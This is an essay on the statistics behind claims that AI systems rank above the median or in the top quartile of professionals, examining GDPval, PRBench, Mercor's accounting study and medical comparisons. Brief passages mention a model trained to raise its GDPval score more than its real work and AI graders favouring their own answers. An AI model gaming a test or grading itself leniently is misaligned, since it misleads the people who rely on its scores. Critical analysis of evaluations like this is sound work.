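It therefore takes at least five people to show that AI is above the median, 11 to support a top-quartile claim and 29 to support the 90th percentile. Claude Opus 5 beat all 12 accountants, which would support a rank of at least the 78th percentile if they were a random sample of junior accountants. A medical study with two physicians can't support a rank above the 22nd percentile, however well the AI does.

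If "top quartile" means the average of the best quarter, which falls near the 90th percentile on a bell curve, the claim needs a sample of 29 people instead of 11.

These are the lowest ranks that the evidence supports, not estimates of the AI's rank. A system that beats two people may be better than everyone in the profession, but two people aren't enough to show it. Some researchers use a stricter, two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. That lowers the limit for 12 people to 74% and raises the number needed for a top-quartile claim to 13.

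The limits also assume that the published study is the only one run. If five teams each test a system at the human median against two people, the chance that at least one team sees the system beat both is 76%. A company that publishes only that result would make an ordinary system look much better than it is.

### When some people do better

An AI system that beats 9 of 12 people has a percentile rank of 75% in the sample, which is the threshold for the top quartile, but the 95% confidence interval for its rank in the wider population runs from about 43% to 95%.

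The lower end is the rank at which the AI would beat nine or more people only 2.5% of the time. The number of people it beats follows the binomial distribution, so we solve

Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ = 0.025, adding up the terms for *k* = 9 to 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 12. The upper end is the rank at which it would beat nine or fewer people 2.5% of the time.

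Beating nine of 12 people isn't enough to tell whether a system ranks at the median or in the top decile. A system at the median would beat at least nine of 12 people in 7% of samples, and a system at the 90th percentile would beat nine or fewer in 11%.

Comparing the system with more people narrows the range, but slowly. If a system beats 75 of 100 people, the interval is about 65% to 83%. A study would need roughly 290 people to narrow it to five points on either side.

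### Where the top quartile begins

Some studies use the human sample to estimate a cut-off, such as the 75th-percentile score, and check whether the AI reaches it. A small sample can't locate the cut-off well either. With 12 people, the 95% interval for the 75th percentile runs from the sixth-lowest score to the highest, which covers more than half of the sample.

We can check this by counting how many of the 12 people score below the true cut-off, which each has a 75% chance of doing. If fewer than six do, the sixth-lowest score is above the cut-off and the interval starts too high. This happens in 1.4% of samples. If all 12 do, the highest score is below the cut-off and the interval ends too low, which happens in 3.2%. The interval therefore misses the true cut-off in 4.6% of samples. Starting it at the seventh-lowest score would raise that to almost 9%.

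A random sample of 12 people includes three from the top quartile on average, but only 26% of such samples have exactly three, and about one in 32 has none.

### Noise in the scores

So far, every score has been a perfect measure of ability. Real scores also depend on luck, because people do better on some tasks than on others. If each person does *m* tasks, and luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, the variance of their average scores (the square of the standard deviation) is

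σ²(observed) = σ²(ability) + σ²(task) / *m*,

where σ(ability) is the spread of people's true abilities and σ(task) is how much one person's score varies from task to task. With few tasks per person, the second term is large, and people look more different from each other than they are.

In an invented profession, true abilities average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 5, and each person's score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. An AI system with a true ability of 65 marks is at the 84th percentile. Even if testers run the AI often enough to measure its ability exactly, its observed rank depends on how many tasks each person does.

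| Tasks per person | Spread of people's observed scores | Observed percentile rank of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 marks | 67 |
| 4 | 7.1 marks | 76 |
| 16 | 5.6 marks | 81 |
| Very many | 5.0 marks | 84 |

Noise in the human scores pulls the AI's rank toward the middle, so a good system looks worse and a bad one looks better. Recruiting more people doesn't correct this, because every new person's score is just as noisy.

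The AI's score is noisy too. If it also does four tasks once each, with the same amount of luck, its score could easily be 5 marks too low or too high. It would rank at the 50th percentile with a score of 60 and at the 92nd with 70.

*TasteBench* (2026) tests how well AI predicts which foods people will like. Its human sample is large, with 627 untrained tasters, but each taster rated only some of the products, and individual results are noisy. The median taster's preference between two products matched the other tasters' average 65% of the time, and the middle half of tasters ranged from 50% to 75%. The best model scored 66.1% on comparable pairs.

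With 627 people, sampling error in the model's rank is small. But if every taster had a true accuracy of 65% and judged only six unrelated pairs, the middle half of their scores would range from 50% to 83% by luck alone. Much of the difference between tasters could therefore be noise, and a model that scores slightly above the median might be well above or below the median taster in true ability.

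### Few tasks and varying runs

A second kind of error comes from the choice of tasks. Even if everyone does the same tasks, a different set might suit the AI better or worse. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that good new test questions are expensive, so some of the best sets are very small. The International Mathematical Olympiad has only six problems a year.

The number of tasks can also make a test look larger than it is. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* has 100 tasks, but they come from 10 simulated companies. A model that misunderstands one company's books may fail several of its tasks for the same reason. If results within a company have a correlation of ρ, and each company has *c* tasks, the test is worth about

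*m* / (1 + (*c* − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With 10 tasks per company and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 tasks would be worth only 36.

A model's results also vary from run to run, because language models choose words partly at random. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) measured both kinds of error in a test based on a detective board game. Players read the introduction to a case, then visit locations, such as a doctor's surgery, to read more clues. They answer the same open questions after the introduction and after each location. An AI grader marks each answer from 0 to 3, and the overall score rewards solving the case and solving it early.

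The scores on the test's 37 questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, and a model's total varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08. The error in a score from one run is therefore

√(0.89² / 37 + 0.08²) = 0.17.

Nearly all of this comes from the small number of questions. Averaging five runs would reduce it only to about 0.15, while using four times as many questions would reduce it to about 0.11.

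An error of 0.17 points changes a model's percentile a lot near the middle of the human scores. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, scored 1.45, and the human average was 1.43. Leelawat and Griffin put the model at the 53rd percentile. On their scale, a score 0.17 points lower would have put it at the 32nd, and one 0.17 points higher at the 73rd.

When people and AI answer the same questions, some of the luck in which questions were chosen cancels out, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The remaining luck comes from questions that are hard only for people or only for AI.

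### Resampling people, tasks and runs

Researchers can estimate the combined effect of these errors by resampling, also called bootstrapping. For a study with 12 people and 40 tasks, a computer draws 12 people at random from the original 12. It puts each person back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It draws 40 tasks in the same way, picks runs of the model, and recalculates the AI's rank from the resulting scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ranks forms the interval.

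Resampling should draw both people and tasks, because otherwise it would treat either the 12 people as the whole profession or the tasks as the only ones that matter. Leelawat and Griffin resampled three sources of variation separately and then together. They ranked two models against five students by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve.

| What they resampled | GPT-5 (estimate: 98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (estimate: 53rd percentile) |
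|---|---|---|
| People | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

The study concludes that GPT-4.1 performed at the average person's level, but the interval of 0 to 91 is consistent with almost any rank. The GPT-5 result is more informative. That model scored 2.10, well above the best student's 1.80, and the study ranks it in the top 5% of people.

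That claim depends heavily on the assumption that human scores follow a bell curve. Without it, we know only that GPT-5 beat five people, which supports a rank of at least 55%. If scores do follow a bell curve, the size of GPT-5's lead is extra evidence, but five people still give a poor estimate of how widely scores vary. A standard calculation that allows for errors in both the average and the spread gives a lower limit of about 70%, not 86%. Resampling probably overstates the evidence here because it can only reuse the same five students, and groups in which some of them appear twice tend to vary even less than the original five.

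Resampling fails when an AI beats everyone in the sample and its rank is the percentage of people it beat. Every resampled group contains only people it beat, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The formula for a clean win avoids this and gives a lower bound of 78% for 12 people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that there is almost no guidance on which intervals to use in AI evaluations with fewer than 100 data points.

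With more data, resampling works well and can show which differences in a ranking are meaningful. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of AI agents at work, compares nine models on 107 sets of tasks and resamples those sets 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the draws, so its lead was not due to chance in which tasks were chosen. The next four models had pass rates between 27.2% and 29.3%, and their order changed from draw to draw, so the data do not support ranking them second through fifth.

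### Allowing for the difficulty of each task

An average treats every task alike, which is unfair if people do different tasks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the tasks together. In a common version, the probability that person *i* completes task *j* is

*P*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the person's ability, *b*ⱼ is the task's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ shows how sharply the task separates strong people from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

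For example, one accountant completes six of ten easy tasks, each with a difficulty of −1, and another completes five of ten hard tasks, each with a difficulty of 1. If *a* is 1 for every task, their estimated abilities are about −0.6 and 1, so the second accountant ranks higher despite the lower raw score. Not everyone has to do every task, as long as enough people share tasks to put everyone on the same scale.

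The method provides a margin of error for each ability. When *a* is 1, the standard error is

1 / √(Σ*P*(1 − *P*)),

with one term for each task. Twelve tasks on which someone has a 50% chance give a standard error of 0.58. If abilities in the profession have a standard deviation of 1, a person at the median could easily appear anywhere between the 28th and 72nd percentiles.

Tasks that are much too easy or too hard are less useful for estimating ability. If the chance of success on each of the 12 tasks were 98%, the standard error would be 2.06. A perfect score sets no upper limit on ability, because any sufficiently able system would get everything right.

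Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might improve on simple averages in their proposed tests of AI and people. But the method still needs a larger sample, because a dozen people are too few to estimate the difficulty of many tasks well. It also usually assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. AI's uneven abilities can break this assumption, and a single number for its ability can then be misleading. Researchers can check for this by looking for tasks on which the AI's results differ greatly from the method's predictions.

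### "Better than the best human"

When a study reports that AI beat its best human participant, the strength of that result depends on how many people took part, even though it sounds stronger than beating the median.

In a random sample, people's percentile ranks are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. On average, *n* people divide that range into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the best of them sits at

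*n* / (*n* + 1).

On average, the best of two people is at the 67th percentile, the best of five at the 83rd and the best of 12 at the 92nd. The average for the best of two is thus below the top quartile. Individual samples vary, and in one sample out of 20 the best of 12 people is below the 78th percentile. The table of clean wins has the same 78% because beating everyone means beating the best person.

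Burnell and colleagues considered requiring AI to match the highest human score in every faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The highest score depends on one person, so adding a single outstanding participant can raise it substantially.

The top scorer in a small sample has usually been lucky. In the invented profession, if 12 people do four tasks each, the best average score is typically about 71.5 marks. The top scorer's true ability is about 66 on average, so they would probably score closer to that on four new tasks. An AI system that narrowly loses to the top scorer may therefore have higher true ability.

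Some studies use the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill in designing experiments, does this, and its confidence intervals allow for the choice of tasks and runs but not of experts. Such a baseline combines the work of several people, and possibly no individual could match it.

In the invented profession, if 12 people each do eight tasks, the best person averages about 70 marks. A composite of the best attempt at each task averages about 78, which only about one person in 700 would reach over eight tasks. With two people per task, the composite averages about 66, which is at the 85th percentile of individuals. That is higher than the 67th percentile, where the better of two people falls on average on a single task, because few people do that well on task after task.

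Leelawat and Griffin calculated a similar composite to estimate how high a score in their detective game could go. They averaged the highest score that any student or model run got on each question, which came to 2.45. The best student averaged 1.80 and the best model 2.14.

A composite can still be a useful target for an employer who could assign each task to the person who does it best. It is also a demanding test, since AI that beats a composite of many experts has probably beaten each of them overall. But losing to a composite doesn't show that AI is worse than the best professional, or even than most professionals.

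### A larger sample of the wrong people

All these formulas assume that researchers chose people at random from the population the claim is about. If the sample is unrepresentative, the formulas describe the AI's rank in a different population.

Beating all 12 people in a pool of contractors supports a rank of at least 78% among people like those contractors. If scores follow a bell curve, the lower limit for the whole occupation is about 61% when the contractors average half a standard deviation below their occupation, and about 90% when they average half a standard deviation above it.

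Testing more people from the same pool narrows the interval but does not correct the bias. A system at the median of the occupation would outrank 69% of the weaker contractors. In a sample of 12 it might beat eight, with an interval of 35% to 90%, which includes the correct rank of 50%. In a sample of 1,000 it would beat about 690, with an interval of roughly 66% to 72%, so the larger study would almost always exclude the correct rank.

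This problem remains even if results stabilise as more people join. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems that play invented people contradict themselves under questioning. For comparison, they gave 63 real people the same 50-question interview. They used snowball sampling, in which participants help to recruit others, and continued for about five rounds until the scores stabilised. Avoiding crowdsourcing platforms probably gave them more honest answers.

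But people tend to know others like themselves, so each round may have added more of the same kind of person. The stable scores show that further rounds would probably have changed little, but they don't show that the 63 people resembled the general public. If an AI system had beaten all of them, the formula would have given a lower limit of 95%, but that limit is valid only for a random sample.

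Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing their sample with the whole profession on traits such as years of experience, and giving more weight to underrepresented groups. This adjusts only for traits they have recorded. If the best accountants were too busy to take part, the sample would still lack them after weighting by experience.

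## Blind comparison of finished office work

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work, a professional compares two finished pieces of work on the same task, one from an AI system and one from another professional, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. The test doesn't give each person a score, which the calculations in the previous section need. The best reported win-or-tie rate for an AI system rose from 47.6% in the first results to 84.9% in April 2026. The later figure doesn't by itself show top-quartile performance, because converting it into a rank among professionals requires assumptions that can't be checked with GDPval's data.

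### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, it chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, up to five per sector. Its GPT-4o model classified each occupation's tasks, as listed in a US government database, as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, with more weight given to frequent, important and relevant tasks. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations, which include lawyers, financial analysts, order clerks and film editors, earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. The list also includes registered nurses, but only for work they can do on a computer, such as writing a care plan.

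The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, usually some files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The expert who wrote the request also supplied the human answer, and probably knew better than anyone what a good answer should contain. Others reviewed each task at least three times, and someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete it from the information given.

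The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, but the published results come from a "gold" subset of 220, or five per occupation. The median gold task took a professional five hours, and the longest took 100 hours. The subset covers 26 of the 41 general work activities in the government database, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks.

Graders come from the same occupation as the task. They see the request, the files and at least two unlabelled pieces of work, then rank the work and explain their rankings. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the first results, each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, but all of them use the same 220 human products.

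Graders could sometimes guess which piece came from an AI. OpenAI removed the models' names from file names but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader's strong opinions about AI could therefore have affected the ranking.

### The results so far

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025 with 47.6%. The paper's cost analysis gives win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

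A win-or-tie rate counts every tie as a success for the AI. If two equally good workers tie in 20% of comparisons and each wins 40%, both have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. An AI system that is as good as the experts should therefore score above 50% whenever there are ties. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so its win-or-tie rate was 47.6%. *GDPval* nevertheless describes models as matching or beating the experts in "just over half the tasks". OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), says "just under half", which is consistent with the 47.6% rate.

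| Model | Reported | Win-or-tie rate | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | Professionals |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | A panel of people |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not reported |

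OpenAI ran the first test itself, and the later figures appeared in news reports about its new models. *OpenAI’s Latest Model Is Scarily Good at These Important Work Functions* (2025) says that human judges decided the comparisons for GPT-5.2. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4*, and the April figures from Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Neither outlet mentions an independent test or says whether people or a model graded the work. With only 220 tasks, the gaps of two or three points between some leading models could be due to chance.

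OpenAI has since put less weight on the original test. The table of professional tests in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval result. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra, but gives neither model's score. A gain of 6.2 points could take a model from 40% to 46.2% or from 85% to 91.2%, so the gain alone doesn't show how well either model performed.

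Outside OpenAI, the research firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which every model gets web access and a command line through the same software. It rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1890 and GPT-5.5 a rating of 1769. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 121 points means that the stronger model should win

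1 / (1 + 10^(−121/400)) = 67%

of their comparisons. These ratings help a buyer choose between models, but they don't rank either model among professionals.

### From a win rate to a rank

GDPval, like the Remote Labor Index, has only one professional's work for each task, so it can't show where the AI would rank among professionals doing the same task.

The previous section's model of ability and luck shows what is missing. Suppose skill and task luck both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ(skill) and σ(task), and luck varies equally for people and AI. If the AI's skill is *a* above the profession's average, its chance of beating a randomly chosen professional is

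Φ(*a* / √(σ²(skill) + 2σ²(task))),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The 2 is there because both sides have luck.

A better worker loses more comparisons when luck has a larger effect on each piece of work. A system at the 75th percentile of skill has *a* = 0.67 σ(skill). If task luck varies twice as much as skill, the square root is 3 σ(skill) and the system wins Φ(0.22), or about 59% of comparisons. If task luck varies half as much as skill, the square root is 1.22 σ(skill) and the system wins Φ(0.55), or about 71%.

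Running the formula backwards gives the rank that a win rate would imply.

| Win rate | Rank if luck varies half as much as skill | Equally | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 62 | 67 | 78 |
| 70.9% | 75 | 83 | 95 |
| 84.9% | 90 | 96 | 99.9 |

GPT-5.2's rate of 70.9% would place it anywhere from the edge of the top quartile to the 95th percentile. GDPval's data can't narrow this range because they include only one expert product per task, which isn't enough to separate an expert's skill from luck.

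The first row gives the median only if there are no ties, the experts are typical of their profession, and the AI is about equally good at all the work. OpenAI's experts were probably better than average. If they averaged half a standard deviation above their profession's mean, and luck varied as much as skill, a system at the profession's 75th percentile would win 54% of comparisons, instead of the 65% it would win against typical experts. Its win rate would then understate its rank in the profession.

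Ties have the opposite effect. If 20 points of GPT-5.5's 84.9% were ties and each counted as half a win, its rate would be 74.9%, and its rank in the middle column of the table would fall from the 96th percentile to the 88th.

An average across occupations can also be misleading. On a test with equal numbers of accountants and lawyers, a system that beat every accountant and lost to every lawyer would win half of its comparisons, despite being far from the median in both fields. GDPval's first results varied a lot by sector. The best models came close to parity with experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

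OpenAI could measure where an AI system ranks among professionals by having several professionals do each task and comparing their work with one another's as well as with the AI's. If lawyers at the 75th percentile beat other lawyers only 59% of the time, an AI system would match them by beating lawyers 59% of the time.

### How well graders agree

Two human graders of the same AI work on GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time. Cases where only one grader calls a tie count as half agreement. OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time.

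The five-point gap is larger than it sounds, because two people who chose between two pieces of work by tossing coins would agree half the time. Human graders beat that by about 21 points and the automated grader by about 16. Chance agreement is also higher when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. This is one reason to be cautious about OpenAI's finding that graders agree most about weaker models.

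If graders make mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 71% means that each picks the better work about 82% of the time. An AI system that was truly better on 70% of tasks would then win only about 63% of comparisons, because random mistakes pull the rate toward 50%. But graders can also disagree without either being mistaken, since one manager may have more use for a two-page memo and another for the full calculation.

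The automated grader's results match human grades less often for OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to rate their own answers more highly. The grader also can't use the internet, can run code only in Python, and handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons and says the grader isn't reliable enough to replace experts.

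### Marking against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall preference with a list of smaller judgements. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test from Scale AI, uses rubrics to grade answers to 600 questions in finance and 500 in law. The 182 professionals who wrote the questions drew on their own work and on questions from clients. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from 10 for something essential down to −10 for an error that makes the answer worthless or harmful. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

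In an invented example, an answer to a tax question can earn 10, 6 and 4 marks for three good points and lose 8 for recommending an illegal deduction. An answer that makes the first two points and also recommends the deduction scores (10 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 40%. Without the penalty it would score 80%.

To check the judge, the researchers had two experts mark answers to 101 questions, all written by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

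κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Who marked | Kappa with an expert |
|---|---|
| A second expert | 0.589 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 0.603 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* reports raw agreement of 80.2% between o4-mini and the experts, and 79.6% among the experts themselves. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and about as good. If chance agreement is 50%, the same formula gives a kappa of roughly 0.42 for GDPval's human graders. Graders can probably agree more easily on whether an answer mentions a filing deadline than on which of two reports is better.

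These results support using an AI judge for finance and law questions with written answers, but they don't show that the judge is fair to every model. The researchers pooled the marks for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a judge that was slightly generous to one and strict with the other could still do well on average. The judge's agreement with experts also doesn't show that the rubric catches mistakes its author didn't foresee. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but an answer loses no marks for an error that no criterion covers.

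PRBench tested 20 models and no people, so it can't show where a model would rank among humans. The best scores in November 2025 were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the questions, they were 0.39 and 0.37. These scores are out of date, since they come from GPT-5 and other models of that period. A professional who left out some of the optional points would also score below 1.

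### Layout, length and serious mistakes

Appearance affected GDPval's first results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout and other aesthetics, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, including calculations and following instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 won more often overall, but an employer who cares most about correct figures might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the results by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 46% on PDFs, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Claude may have done better on the formatted files because graders liked their layout. But *GDPval* notes that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

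One experiment separates the effect of layout from the effect of task choice. OpenAI gave GPT-5 general instructions to turn its work into images, look at every page, fix formatting errors and avoid unnecessary words. The stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of slide files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points. Part of the gain is a real improvement, since a client would also prefer a report without black squares, but it isn't evidence of better professional judgement, because the instructions didn't add to GPT-5's knowledge of law or accounting.

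Length is a similar problem for rubrics, because an answer that covers more material has more chances to meet a criterion. In PRBench, however, longer answers didn't reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models wrote nearly twice as much as the best performers, and Kimi K2 Thinking matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in finance with much shorter answers. Penalties for irrelevant material may help. OpenAI now adjusts for length in HealthBench Professional, one of its rubric-based medical tests.

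A preference also doesn't show how bad the losing work is. OpenAI asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts favoured GPT-5's work after all. They rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's in nearly half, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. About 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a label for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

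GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up just under 2% of its work. Even failures this rare can outweigh good average performance. OpenAI estimates that a professional's time on a gold task costs $361. Uncaught mistakes costing $20,000 each would add about that much to the average cost of a task. Nobody rated the experts' work in the same way, so we don't know how often people make such mistakes. Newer models may make fewer of them than GPT-5.

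Checking the work takes time. OpenAI's announcement says that models finish GDPval tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but this leaves out human review. The paper's own formula for a professional who tries the model once and redoes any work that isn't good enough is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time for review, *w* is the win rate and *H* is the time the professional needs alone. The averages are 109 minutes for review and 404 minutes for doing the task. With GPT-5, the job as a whole gets done 1.12 times as fast. With a win rate of 84.9% and everything else unchanged, it would get done about 2.3 times as fast.

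### What critics object to

Critics' most common complaint is that GDPval's instructions are too complete. SemiAnalysis, which makes the rival GDPx test, argues that GDPval's prompts supply every needed detail, whereas finding that information is a large part of most jobs, Under30CEO reports. OpenAI agrees that this is a limit and adds in its paper that the test leaves out company software and knowledge that people pick up on the job.

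OpenAI tried to measure the effect of missing context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage, because the human work came from experts who had written the full requests. To find out whether people cope better with vague instructions, OpenAI would have to give the short prompts to other professionals too.

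In *GDPx*, SemiAnalysis's account of its test, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay off most, and they left out government, real estate and insurance. That approach makes sense for tracking the most capable models, but OpenAI's wider range of occupations is better for a claim about professionals in general.

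Each task has only one human product for comparison. This problem has received less attention, and OpenAI's plans would not fix it. The paper presents the win rate as having no upper limit, because OpenAI could replace the human work with that of increasingly strong models. Such a test could still rank new models, but it would no longer compare them with people.

OpenAI designed GDPval and ranks its own products on it. It used its own models to screen the tasks, though experts made the final decisions. It ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer app so that Claude could create files, and ran its own models with web search and a code tool. It also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval and reported that the score improved, though such training can raise a score more than it improves real work.

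There are also reasons to trust OpenAI's results. Its first results ranked a competitor's model highest, it published the prompts and files for all 220 gold tasks, and the paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading research conference. But OpenAI published later scores in less detail, and company figures can change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, then later restored it to 4.2%. Outsiders could repeat the GDPval comparisons with their own graders, but they would need professionals from 44 occupations and more than an hour for each comparison.

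## Doctors, lawyers and accountants tested on the same cases as AI

GDPval compares AI with one professional per task, but researchers in accounting, medicine and law have given the same cases to AI and several practitioners. Such a study can at least show that the AI beat the average participant. Showing that the AI is above the median practitioner or in the top quartile also requires participants who are representative of the profession, and enough of them to put the lower limit on the AI's percentile rank above 50% or 75%, respectively.

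### Accounting

Mercor's accounting study had the most one-sided result. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on every attempt, while the 12 junior accountants averaged about 37%. If the 12 were a random sample, outscoring all of them would put the model at the 78th percentile or higher.

The tasks were hard even for licensed accountants, who averaged 37%. Barton reports that the task writers had expected juniors to average only 30% and mid-level accountants 55%. Mercor had simplified the tasks from its APEX-Accounting benchmark, whose writers tried to create tasks that AI models would fail (a form of adversarial selection). Those writers added realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that build on one another, so missing a single number could ruin the whole result.

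Suppose a month-end close requires ten figures, and the last seven depend on the third. An accountant who misses one invoice in the third figure but does everything else correctly scores 20%. In a real office, a colleague might have caught the mistake. One of the task writers called the traps realistic but added that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."

These tasks were built to defeat AI but ended up favouring it over people. According to Barton, testers kept adding details until models failed, and newer models then learned to handle those details while people still found them hard. Some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. The full benchmark is still difficult for AI too, and the highest score Mercor lists is 71.5%.

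Mercor has a commercial interest in these results. It hires professionals to train and test AI models, and told Fortune (2026) that it had taken on 30,000 contractors in the previous year. According to the investment research site Sacra, it also sells businesses a product for building AI agents in accounting and other fields. Ramp, its partner on the benchmark, makes an AI platform for accountants (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*). Mercor can benefit from low scores, which help it sell training data, and from high scores, which help it sell AI agents. The scores may still be right, but they would be more convincing if an independent team repeated the test.

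The study supports a top-quartile claim, in the weaker sense of reaching the 75th percentile, among junior accountants working alone on well-defined month-end closes. The claim doesn't extend to mid-level accountants, because Mercor didn't test them. If they did average 55%, some might score 100% and tie with the model.

### Medicine: written cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors in six experiments. *Science* published the paper in April 2026, but the models date from late 2024 and OpenAI has since replaced them, so the results show what AI could do in late 2024.

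The paper refers to a baseline of "hundreds of physicians". Most of these people took part in a single experiment, which had the largest sample and some of the least dramatic results. In it, a nationally representative group of 553 practitioners (492 doctors and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease before and after a test. GPT-4, an earlier model, did about as well as o1-preview, and both gave much more consistent estimates than the practitioners. On one case, about poor blood flow to the heart, o1-preview's estimates after the test were far better than the practitioners'.

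The widely quoted results come from smaller groups. In all but one of the experiments, the researchers tested o1-preview on cases from earlier studies and compared its answers with the doctors' earlier results. Two of these experiments show how widely the doctors' scores varied. In the table, the ranges in brackets cover the middle half of their scores on individual cases.

| Task | Doctors | Doctors' median | o1-preview's median |
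|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next steps in care, 5 cases | 46 with their usual resources | 34% (23–48%) | 89% |
| | 46 who could also use GPT-4 | 41% (31–54%) | 89% |
| Diagnosis, 6 cases | 25 with their usual resources | 74% (63–84%) | 97% |
| | 25 who could also use GPT-4 | 76% (66–87%) | 97% |

In the care cases, the top quarter of scores from doctors without AI started at 48%, while o1-preview scored 89%. After adjusting for differences between cases and doctors, the researchers estimated the model's lead over doctors without AI at 48 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 38 to 59. In the diagnosis cases, the model also scored above the top-quarter cutoff, but it answered only six cases, once each. The confidence interval for its lead there runs from −0.4 to 40.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

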